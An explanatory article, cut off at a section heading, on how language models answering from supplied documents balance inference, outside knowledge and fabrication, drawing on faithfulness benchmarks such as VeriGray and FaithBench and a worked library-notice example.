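# Answering beyond the supplied documents: where legitimate inference ends and fabrication begins

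## What it means to answer from supplied documents

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. People often give it documents along with a request, such as a report to summarize or a contract and a question about what happens if they pay late. They may also type a question into a company's help page, where software finds relevant articles and passes them to the model. In each case the user expects the answer to come from the supplied documents, also called the context. When the documents answer only part of the question, the model can draw a conclusion from what they do contain, add something every reader knows, say that the documents do not settle the matter (abstention), or make something up (fabrication). A model that never goes beyond the documents' wording will leave many reasonable questions unanswered, but one that does so freely will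 make mistakes that users can't easily notice.

Looking up text and then answering from it goes by the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who built a system with two parts. A retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, compares it with similar lists for 21 million passages of Wikipedia, and picks out the few passages that match best. A generator, which is a language model, then receives the question and a passage joined into one input and writes the answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is roughly a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

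p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) measures how well a passage matches the question, and p(y | x, z) measures how likely the generator is to write that answer given that passage. Nothing in the formula forces the answer to come from z. The generator had learned from a large body of text before it was connected to Wikipedia, and it can draw on that too. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions people typed into a search engine, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the right answer. A system that can only copy from the passages would have scored zero in those cases, and Lewis and colleagues listed this difference as an advantage of their design.

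### Why a model's own knowledge enters

Outside knowledge is any information the model has that the supplied documents do not contain. Most of it comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Stored facts help the model make those predictions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between pretraining, which rewards recall, and users' later expectation that the model will rely on the text they supply.

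They tested this account by changing the training text. Before pretraining, they replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, so that a model could learn how sentences work but very little about anyone in particular. Models trained this way could answer almost no factual questions from memory. Given retrieved Wikipedia passages, though, they did better than otherwise identical models trained on the original text. At 1.7 billion parameters, they scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7 for the ordinary models, and abstained more often, 19% of the time compared with 11%. These models are very small by current standards, so the size of the gain may not carry over to large ones, but the comparison is still good evidence that training on recall is part of the cause.

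Telling a model to use only the documents does not fully stop it from relying on its own beliefs. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified what each of six models believed on a set of questions, then gave it passages that agreed with those beliefs or contradicted them. Some contradictions were plausible and others absurd, such as a passage attributing the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. When told to ignore their own beliefs and answer from the passage alone, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted those beliefs. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model, had the largest gap, about 31 points between agreeing and absurd passages. Passages also affected answers when the instruction was to disregard them and answer from memory. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting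 one.

The same contradictions hardly mattered when the model only had to copy out the relevant sentence, and a newer experiment found a similarly small effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to turn small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some sets were true, and in others the researchers had swapped in the wrong names, places or dates. The altered facts lowered the average score for sticking to the input by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The intrusion of a model's own knowledge therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. It is probably larger when the model answers a question that the documents only partly cover, because that task is much less like copying.

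In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models multiple-choice questions, added short claims attributed to a user or to a document, and fitted a statistical model to see what predicted a correct final answer. On average, the model's prior knowledge of the answer accounted for 44.3% of the combined influence of prior knowledge, user claims and document claims; for the GPT-4o family the figure was 77.1%. But when a document asserted a wrong answer, the 27 models kept their own correct one only about 31% of the time. The models are now old, and a one-line claim is a poor substitute for a full document, so the exact shares matter less than the finding that both prior knowledge and documents affect the answer.

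A correct answer does not prove that the model used the documents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of question answering over document collections, tests for this by having six leading models guess every answer without any documents. Random guessing on the yes/no and two-way questions would get about 3% of all answers right. The models did better than chance on those questions, which means they had already learned some of the answers in training.

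### Faithful and factual

A statement is *faithful* if the supplied documents support it, even if it is false, and *factual* if it is true, even if the documents don't contain it.

In one case from an experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, faithfulness to the input conflicted with factual accuracy. The Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620, but an altered input dated it to 2013, so an answer of 2013 would have been faithful to the input but false. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, gave the true date and so departed from the input, despite instructions to use only the input and keep every value exactly as it stood.

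Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish faithfulness from factual correctness in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in an answer. The answer fails on faithfulness if it contains a claim that R does not support, written R ⊭ c. It fails on factual correctness if it contains a claim that R contradicts, written R ⊨ ¬c, or a specific claim (a name, a date, a number) that is false. A bare correct answer passes both criteria, while a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail attached, fails both. A correct answer with an extra detail that is true but absent from R fails only on faithfulness.

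This disagreement affects real test results. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, R was the short reference answer that comes with a quiz-style dataset. The study compared human annotators' verdicts on factual errors in 900 model answers with those of judge models, which are language models that score other models' answers. Judges whose instructions described faithfulness tended to mark answers as wrong that the humans had passed. Most judges came closer to the human verdicts when their instructions described factual correctness instead. Valjakka and colleagues do not reject faithfulness in general, since it is often what testers want to measure for summaries and RAG.

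A faithful response can still fail to answer the user's question. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions over workplace documents, scores correctness separately from faithfulness, by checking whether the response contains the expected answer. If the question had an answer, a response that only reports missing evidence may be faithful but still count as incorrect. A response can also contain the expected answer but include unsupported claims.

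Researchers also call reasoning "faithful" when its written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many researchers confuse this separate property with faithfulness to the input.

### Entailment and what a reader would infer

The definition of "faithful" depends on the word "support", which has a strict reading and a looser one. The strict reading is *entailment*, where one text entails another if the second cannot be false when the first is true. For example, "John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book".

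Much of what readers ordinarily infer from a text does not pass this test. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) give the example "There are Algerians in Paris". Any reader will conclude that there are Algerians in France, but that depends on Paris being in France, which the sentence does not state and which could change if borders moved. They also consider a report that most of the passengers in a crash survived. Readers infer that some died, although the report would still be true if everyone had lived. The test also allows too much in some cases. A text that contradicts itself can never be true, so by the definition it entails every statement, including those about unrelated subjects.

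People who build datasets for testing language software therefore use a looser test. The guidelines for a 2011 competition run by NIST, the US standards institute (*7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011*), count a text as entailing a statement when people who read the text would normally infer that the statement is very probably true. The guidelines assume that readers have an ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge, so the sentence about France passes. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes earlier instructions that told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. Poliak adds that "inference" would be a better name for the task than "entailment" if it were being named afresh.

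The looser test describes what readers do, and readers sometimes jump to conclusions. Korman and colleagues replace "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring", so that the test depends on good reasons. They also point out two ways this relation differs from logical entailment. First, more text can cancel an inference. If the report of the crash also said "in fact, all of them did", nobody would conclude that some passengers died. Second, a text may justify one conclusion, and that conclusion may justify another, without the text justifying the second conclusion, for instance because small doubts add up.

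What counts as faithful depends on the checker's instructions. The judge model in *Averaging Bias* (2026) passes a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it, and fails doubtful cases. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) treats knowledge of what words mean as part of the document and knowledge of the world as external to it, and distinguishes several levels of support.

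An older distinction sorts hallucinations, the field's usual word for false or unsupported output, by their relation to the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and separated *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent or contradict the article, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something it lacks. More than 70% of the summaries written by the models of the time contained at least one hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong.

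By the same count, 73.1% of the summaries written by BBC journalists also contained something that was not in the article, presumably because the journalists knew the story. One model correctly supplied the year 2016 for an election that its article left undated. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable when they are true and improve the summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that true additions could improve summaries. Some later writers use "extrinsic" more negatively. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, applies it to output that conflicts with reality or with the training data, so the term no longer covers a correct date that the article omits.

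### A library notice and six possible answers

A public library puts up a notice dated 3 March 2026:

> Closed for repairs from Monday 9 March. Work expected to take ten working days. Books due may be returned to the Mill Street branch, open Tuesday to Saturday. Fines suspended while the library is closed.

A reader gives the notice to a language model and asks what to do with a book due on Monday 16 March, and when the library reopens. The model has the notice and whatever it learned in training. It could write any of the following sentences:

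- (a) Fines are suspended during the closure.
- (b) Mill Street is shut on the due date.
- (c) The work should end about Friday 20 March.
- (d) The library will probably reopen on 21 or 23 March.
- (e) Nothing will be owed if the book comes back after reopening.
- (f) Mill Street has a 24-hour book drop.

Which of these may the model say, and how should it say them?

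## Reading how far the request lets the model go

How far the model may go beyond the notice depends first on what the reader has asked for, so a model that misreads the request can make a mistake even when what it adds is true. Some requests forbid outside material. Others allow it, as long as the reader can tell it apart from the contents of the notice. A request for help with a plan often needs outside material, because the notice covers only part of the reader's problem.

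### Cues in the request

An explicit restriction is the clearest cue. "Answer only from this notice" rules out facts the model learned in training, even true ones, but still allows reasoning from the text. If the notice says a branch opens from Tuesday to Saturday, the model can say it is shut on Monday, because any reader could work that out. Someone who wants only the exact wording has to ask for a quotation. "According to the notice" is weaker because it specifies where the answer should come from but doesn't forbid a separate remark. "Use this notice to help me plan" makes the notice a starting point that the model can add to.

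Many requests contain no such phrase, and then the task is usually the best guide. Someone who asks for a summary, a translation or a list of dates wants to know what is in the document and will assume that every sentence of the reply comes from it, while someone who asks for advice wants a problem solved. But the task isn't always a reliable guide. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined, BBC journalists often added facts that weren't in the article, and presumably few readers minded.

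The developer, the company or person who builds a product on top of a model, can also set limits through standing instructions that users normally do not see. When those instructions conflict with the user's, the model needs an order of priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls this order the chain of command. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed the order, from highest priority to lowest, as rules that nobody can override, system-level instructions, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines, which are weak defaults.

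Suppose the library puts the model on its help page and tells it to answer only from current notices. A reader cannot lift that restriction by asking for the model's best guess about the reopening date. If a site's developer allows general knowledge, however, a reader can still ask the model to use only the notice.

Higher stakes make an unmarked addition more harmful. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that the information company Thomson Reuters trained for legal, tax and news work. They rewarded it for using sources faithfully and citing them accurately, which they call "vital to reducing hallucinations in high-stakes settings". They also observe that a very old court ruling may still be binding, while others have been replaced by later rulings. A lawyer who supplies an old judgment may therefore badly need to be told that a higher court has since overturned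 it, which the judgment itself won't show. High stakes are a reason to keep outside material separate and to demand more support for it, but not always a reason to leave it out.

What the reader can check also matters. Someone who has the notice open can compare it with the answer, but a visitor to a help page often sees only the answer and cannot tell which sentences came from the library's articles. If the output goes straight into a spreadsheet, there may be no room for a caveat, and a date the model supplied from memory will look the same as one from the document. In that case the model should leave the cell empty.

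### The library question under strict and open instructions

The question about the reopening date shows how the right answer changes with the request.

| Request | What the answer may contain | A suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Copy out the reopening date." | The notice's own words | The notice gives no reopening date. |
| "Using only this notice, when does the library reopen?" | The notice and conclusions from it | The notice gives no reopening date. The repairs start on 9 March and should take ten working days, so they should end about 20 March. |
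| "When does the library reopen?" | The same, plus outside knowledge that the reader can recognize as such | As above. Building work often overruns, so check with the library before you go. |
| "Help me plan, using whatever you know." | Outside knowledge is welcome | Don't plan around 20 March, because building work often overruns. Take the book to Mill Street instead. |

The advice about the book changes in a similar way. Under the strict instruction, the model can tell the reader to take the book to Mill Street by Saturday 14 March or from Tuesday 17 March, since the branch is shut on the due date. It can also say that the library charges no fines while it is closed. Under the open instruction, the model can add that many libraries let borrowers renew online, which might save the trip, and point out that the notice does not mention online renewal.

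No instruction in the table makes sentence (f), about the 24-hour book drop, acceptable. Permission to use outside knowledge covers only information the model has. It may have learned that many libraries have a book drop, but it has no information about this branch.

### What the laboratories' guidance asks for

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and take care in their work. "Faithful" here means loyal to what a person wants, not supported by a document. OpenAI explains in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

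*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from the updated spec that describes two opposite mistakes. A model that "follows instructions only literally" is least useful in the cases its users did not anticipate. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to raise things the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email, the model can help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction that they will regret it as a choice they have already made.

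A reader who writes "only from this notice" and then asks when the library reopens might be glad of a general estimate. The model should still keep to the restriction, but it can offer to go beyond the notice. It should not assume that the reader typed the restriction carelessly. Mowshowitz reports that, under the Spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings where it can and ask for clarification as needed. For the library question, the model can often do both in two sentences, by stating what the notice supports and then offering to estimate the date.

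Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases the Model Spec's honesty value as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". In the February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, stating assumptions and expressing uncertainty were only guidelines, so a developer or user who wanted answers without them could turn them off.

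OpenAI also revised the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A reader might ask, "Since the library reopens on the 20th, can I return my book that afternoon?" The notice gives an expected length for the repairs but no reopening date, so a plain yes or no would accept a premise the notice does not support.

These principles leave a good deal to judgment, and the Spec's examples may not help much with difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do when considerations conflict. The Spec also describes intended behavior, and OpenAI cautions that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted by the German news site KIberblick in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

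The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to express no more and no less confidence than it has. Claude should usually follow a developer's restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if the developer doesn't state one. It should still tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. On the library's help page, that would mean telling the reader that it cannot estimate a reopening date there, rather than giving a vague reply that obscures this.

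OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1, from April 2025, contains two sample instructions for questions about documents. The strict one tells the model to use only the supplied documents and to say it lacks the information if they do not contain the answer, even if the user insists. The looser one makes the documents the default source but lets the model add basic knowledge if the answer requires it and the model is confident. It does not tell the model to mark what it adds, so a developer who wants that has to say so. Anthropic advises developers to restrict Claude explicitly to the supplied documents where that matters, to tell it that it may say it does not know, and to have it copy out relevant passages from long documents before answering.

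If a developer writes only "use the documents", it is unclear which of these two arrangements they want. An explicit sentence is easy to add and removes most of that doubt, but the experiments of Sun and colleagues showed that it does not guarantee the model will comply.

### When the document is wrong

Suppose a teacher asks a model to summarize a student's essay, and the essay describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The model writes that Confucius was a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. That is true, but the teacher now believes the student got it right. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this example to introduce the term *harmful factuality hallucination*, in which a model contradicts its source by correcting an error in it.

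They measured how often this happens by planting errors in 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. The passages came from a dataset that marks the names of people, places and other entities, and the researchers replaced these names in two ways. One used BERT, an older language model that represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. They took the vector v for a name, added random noise, and picked the vocabulary word whose vector pointed in the direction closest to that of the result:

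v̂ = v + α · δ

Here δ is the noise and α sets its strength. A small α might replace Einstein with Bohr, another physicist, and a larger one might replace him with Neumann, whose field is further away. In the other method, a language model such as GPT-4o chose a replacement of the same type and similar length that was not a synonym, for example Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein.

Eight models then summarized and rephrased the altered passages and answered open-ended and multiple-choice questions about them. Five came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o4-mini), and the other three were Llama models from Meta with about one, three and eight billion parameters. The researchers sorted each output by which names it contained. The model had followed the source if only the planted name appeared, and had silently corrected it if only the original name appeared. Other outputs contained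 both names or neither.

When summarizing passages altered with BERT, GPT-4o silently corrected just over 5% of the planted errors, and GPT-4o-mini corrected about half as many. The largest Llama model made such corrections about twice as often as the smallest. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models correct more errors because they have more world knowledge. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only two model families, and several of the OpenAI models have since been retired from ChatGPT. The rates for current models could be quite different.

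Position made a larger difference than model size. GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of the errors in the first quarter of a passage, 2.4% of those in the middle half and 1.0% of those in the last quarter. It corrected names central to the passage's subject most often. Wikipedia articles tend to put their main facts at the start, so the effect of position may partly reflect what kind of fact appears there. Either way, this is a problem for summaries, because the model is most likely to silently correct the facts a reader most wants. Making the planted names less similar to the originals had little effect. For GPT-4.1, it raised the correction rate only from 5.88% to 6.25%.

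To see what was going on, the researchers read some of the outputs that contained both names, and found three recurring mechanisms:

- *Error correction*: the model puts the right name in place of the wrong one.
- *Coreference or homonym mixing*: the model confuses what the names refer to, for instance by treating two people as one.
- *Conflation or fabrication*: the model blends details of both into something new.

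GPT-4.1 then scored a sample of these outputs for how strongly each mechanism appeared. Correction dominated in its own outputs, while conflation was more prominent in those of some other models. These scores are weak evidence about what happens inside a model, because they describe the models' output and the grader was one of the models under test. They do suggest that some apparent corrections are really conflations.

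When Li and colleagues added "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and told the models not to use their internal knowledge, silent corrections by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fell by about half. GPT-4.1's rate dropped from over 5% of planted errors to under 2.5%. The two reasoning models, o1 and o4-mini, also improved.

Whether the drop is an improvement depends on what the reader needs. In law, medicine and research, an error may be the most important thing in a document. A wrong dose in a patient's chart could explain what happened to the patient, and a summary that gives the correct dose would hide the error. The model can also be wrong about which version is right. Its training data ends at some date, so it may treat a notice of new opening hours as an error and replace the correct hours with outdated ones.

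Repeating a document's errors without comment can also harm people. If a health service's help page misprints a dose, a model that answers faithfully from the page passes the misprint on to a patient who may never see the page and has no reason to doubt the dose. A reader who asks a practical question wants to learn about the world, and the document is only a means to that.

Tests that use counterfactual documents, which contain deliberate falsehoods, usually count an answer as correct when it repeats the falsehood. *FaithEval*, a benchmark that Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues published in 2024, includes science questions paired with invented passages that support a wrong answer, and the model scores a point for choosing that answer. They found that larger models were not necessarily more faithful to the passages. The benchmark is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can follow a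 document that contradicts what it learned in training. Its score would be a poor target for a model answering from a medical help page, because a perfect score would mean repeating every error on the page.

### Reporting the text and noting the error

A model can avoid both silent options by reporting what the document says and adding that it appears to be wrong. The teacher would read that the essay places Confucius in the US during the Civil War, and that he was in fact a Chinese philosopher who lived more than two thousand years earlier. The summary then describes the essay accurately without misleading anyone about Confucius.

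This also works when the model cannot tell what is true. If the library's notice had announced a closure from "Monday 10 March" 2026, either the weekday or the date would be wrong, because 10 March is a Tuesday that year. A model that silently changed one of them would have an even chance of changing the wrong one. If the model instead repeated the phrase and pointed out the mismatch, the reader could ask the library which day it meant.

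The approach fits other requests less well. A person who asks for a summary of a novel does not want a list of its departures from history, and a user who supplies a made-up case to test an argument already knows it isn't real. Most readers would also prefer a model to fix an obvious spelling mistake without comment. Notes about errors take attention to read, and readers will stop looking at them if many are false alarms. A note is worth making if the reader probably does not know about the error and might act on it or blame the wrong person for it.

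A strict restriction makes this harder. Taken literally, an instruction to use only the text forbids the remark about Confucius, since the correction comes from outside the essay. It still allows the model to point out the mismatched date if the model treats the calendar as part of an ordinary reading of the notice. When only outside knowledge reveals an error, the most defensible course is to answer from the text and add a short, separate warning if the error could do real harm. This keeps the answer within the restriction and fits OpenAI's advice to raise overlooked consequences without taking over the decision. A developer whose software cannot handle an extra sentence should give the model a separate place for the warning, such as a comments field.

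There is little direct evidence on how often models point out errors in the supplied text or how well this works. Li and colleagues' scheme would group a summary that gave the planted name and openly corrected it with summaries that confused the two names, because both kinds contain both names. A multiple-choice test such as *FaithEval* gives the model no credit for choosing the passage's answer and adding that it is false. The argument for noting errors is strong when a reader will rely on the answer, but researchers still need to test it by counting open corrections separately from silent ones and checking what readers believe afterwards.

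## Adding common knowledge to what the documents say

A model can respect the limits of a request only if it can tell which of its sentences the documents support. Some sentences follow from the documents alone. Others follow only with an outside fact, such as what an abbreviation stands for or which country a city is in. Others have no support from the documents or from outside facts.

Many tests of faithfulness allow only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, and a sentence that needs a little outside knowledge can receive either. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the supplied text only partly covers, scored 20 model responses with RAGAS, a standard automatic measure of faithfulness. RAGAS found unsupported material in all 20, including five that the study's author had judged clean, because it counts anything the text does not state, even arithmetic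 on the text's own figures. Human annotators, by contrast, often accept common sense without any rule about how much to allow. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), allowing outside knowledge during checking can change whether a summary is judged consistent with its source.

### VeriGray's labels

In October 2025, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, by Ding, Luo and colleagues, proposed a set of labels that classifies these in-between sentences separately. The accompanying dataset is called VeriGray. In the paper's notation, D is the source document, E is outside knowledge about the world, and s is a sentence from a summary of D. D also includes knowledge of language. D ⊨ s means that D entails s, D ⊭ s means that it does not, and E ∪ D is the document combined with the outside knowledge.

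| Label | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation and state in s has an equivalent in D | The sentence restates the document. |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported | The sentence follows from the document, which never quite states it. |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, and E ∪ D ⊨ s | The sentence follows only with the help of outside knowledge. |
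| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, and E ∪ D ⊭ s | The document does not rule the sentence out, but nothing supports it. |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The document rules the sentence out. |
| Ambiguous | Different labels for different readings | The label depends on how one reads the sentence or the document. |

One article in the dataset reports that the city of Eugene won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had for the 2007 event. A summary added that this was not the first time. The article never says so, but it follows from the facts given, so the sentence is Implicitly-Supported. Another summary credited the fighter Conor McGregor with an eighth title defense that the article attributed to his opponent, so that sentence is Contradicting. A sentence describing a factory as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests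 in 2007" is Ambiguous because it is accurate if 2007 is the year of the protests but unsupported if it is the year of the move.

An annotator can reach the right label by answering a few questions in order:

1. Does the sentence state a fact worth checking? If it only offers to tell the reader more, for example, it gets a separate label, No-Fact.
2. Does the document entail it? If so, the sentence is Explicitly-Supported when the document contains an equivalent for each part, and Implicitly-Supported otherwise.
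3. If the document does not entail it, does the document contradict it? If so, it is Contradicting.
4. If neither, do the document and outside knowledge together entail it? It is Out-Dependent if they do and Fabricated if they don't.

When a sentence has several plausible readings, the annotator answers the questions once for each and uses Ambiguous if the labels differ.

Ding and colleagues' main example comes from an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The article says that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that by 1986 he had six. A summary turned this into six wins at the Masters Tournament. The article neither entails nor contradicts that claim, because it doesn't explain the jacket. But the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, and the six wins follow once that fact is added, so the summary's sentence is Out-Dependent. A golf fan would take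 it for a restatement of the article, while someone who has never watched golf might suspect the model of making it up.

### Four of the library sentences

The same questions sort four of the six sentences about the library notice. The other two, (d) and (e), depend on how likely something is, which these labels do not measure.

Sentence (a), "Fines are suspended during the closure", is Explicitly-Supported, since the notice has it in almost the same words.

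Sentence (b), "Mill Street is shut on the due date", is Implicitly-Supported. The reader gave the due date as a Monday, and the notice lists the branch's opening days as Tuesday to Saturday. The notice doesn't strictly rule out Monday opening, but people who list opening days normally list all of them. Linguists call a conclusion like (b) a conversational implicature, which rests on the assumption that a cooperative writer says as much as she knows (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005, *Local Textual Inference*). In VeriGray, such habits of communication count as knowledge of language, so (b) needs no outside fact.

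Sentence (c), "The work should end about Friday 20 March", is harder to place. Anyone who knows English knows what a working day is, but which days count depends on the country. Ten working days from Monday 9 March end on Friday 20 March in most of Europe, but on Monday 23 March in Ireland, where 17 March is a public holiday. The sentence therefore relies on a fact about the place as well as the notice, so Out-Dependent fits it best. An answer told to use only the notice can still include it, because the label describes a sentence's support, and a reader who could not turn "ten working days" into a date would have little use for the notice. The words "should" and "about" also matter, because Ding and colleagues told the models they tested as checkers that a sentence may be less certain than its document but not more certain. "The work will end on 20 March" would therefore count as Fabricated.

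Sentence (f), "Mill Street has a 24-hour book drop", is Fabricated because nothing available to the reader or the model supports it. But if the library's website listed a book drop, an annotator who found the page would have to relabel the sentence Out-Dependent, even if the model had guessed without ever seeing the page. VeriGray's labels depend on whether support exists somewhere, so a lucky guess and a remembered fact get the same label.

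### What the annotators found

Ding and colleagues used passages from *FaithBench* as their documents. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built that test set to study hallucinations in summaries. Ding and colleagues kept the existing summaries and added new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences. The models were instructed to rely only on the text of the passage.

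Two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI labeled the sentences. If the passage did not directly support a sentence, they searched the web. They could label the sentence Out-Dependent only if they cited a reliable page, such as a Wikipedia article or a report from a major news outlet, and they saved every page they relied on. A second annotator reviewed each label, and five language models then flagged sentences in the clearer categories for another review.

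Even with an instruction to use only the passage, 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent, meaning they relied on something outside it. About 61% were Explicitly-Supported, 13% were Implicitly-Supported, and 15% were unfaithful, meaning Fabricated or Contradicting.

About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 29% for Qwen3-8B. But roughly one in six of GPT-5's sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, one of the highest shares among the models. A two-way test would give GPT-5 an error rate of 6% if it counted all of those sentences as faithful, and more than 20% if it counted them as unfaithful. GPT-5's apparent faithfulness thus depends more on how the test treats outside knowledge than on the model's outright errors.

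These percentages are probably higher than a typical user would see, because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries the automatic detectors disagreed about, and VeriGray reused that selection. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model. The more durable result is that capable models mix outside knowledge into summaries often enough that a score depends on how those sentences are classified, and that models used as checkers have trouble recognizing them.

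### Earlier attempts

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single test for attribution. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s". Suppose P gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. It is reasonable to say that, according to P, he was 25 when the album came out, although P contains only the two dates.

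Rashkin and colleagues give a harder example. A source lists the running times of three films, *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201). The sentence to check gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledged that such background knowledge varies from person to person.

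In practice, a team of nine trained annotators in Hyderabad, India, stood in for the generic hearer. Five of them judged each output, and the majority decided. They were told to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text, and they could set an item aside if its source required expert knowledge. The procedure is workable, but its results reflect what one team knows, and it leaves out the specialist documents on which readers' knowledge differs most.

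Ding and colleagues criticize the framework for relying on an idealized hearer and ignoring annotators' different cultures and expertise. The first criticism is fair, but the second is a little harsh, because Rashkin and colleagues had warned that such differences would influence judgments and suggested treating unanimous and divided verdicts separately. Still, their framework has no way to record why a verdict was divided. The same split among five annotators could mean that the sentence is unclear or that only three of them know the films.

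*FaithBench* used extra labels to try to capture the disagreement. An "unwanted" hallucination is clear and harms the summary. A "benign" one is just as clear, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome. A hallucination is "questionable" when the answer "may differ depending on whom you ask". A model's ranking can change considerably depending on which labels are counted. When only unwanted hallucinations were counted, 49% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, contained at least one, and it ranked fourth of ten models. With questionable and benign ones included, the figure was 84% and the model tied for seventh.

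The 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, found the extra labels hard to apply. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.748 when the choice was between "consistent" and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when they grouped benign cases with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they added "questionable" as a third option. In the first round, before the annotators discussed their disagreements, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

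Ding and colleagues consider both labels too subjective to apply consistently, and they relabeled several sentences to show this. One passage described the shortlist for the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary called it the 2014 prize. All of *FaithBench*'s annotators marked this as consistent. But a reader has to know when the prize began to get from the 46th year to 2014, so the sentence is Out-Dependent under VeriGray's definitions. Another summary of the golf article claimed that Camilo Villegas had tied a record with two holes-in-one. One of four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable. The record was for five holes-in-one in a day by all players combined, so Ding and colleagues labeled the sentence Fabricated.

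The underlying problem with "benign" is that it combines two judgments, whether knowledge supports a sentence and whether a reader would welcome it. VeriGray drops the second, which makes the label easier to apply. But its labels come from two people in the same field using the same search engine, who would probably agree more readily than 11 people of varied backgrounds. The clearer definitions are an improvement, but they may not account for all of the gain in consistency.

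Not all researchers have adopted a middle category. Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026) labeled 1,938 sentences in *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* and classed information from outside the article as extrinsic hallucination, whether or not it was true. In one of their examples, an article described a gunman's final hours at a nightclub, and the summary added that more than 50 people had died and 53 were injured. If news reports confirm those figures, the sentence is Out-Dependent under VeriGray's rules.

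### Limiting which facts may count

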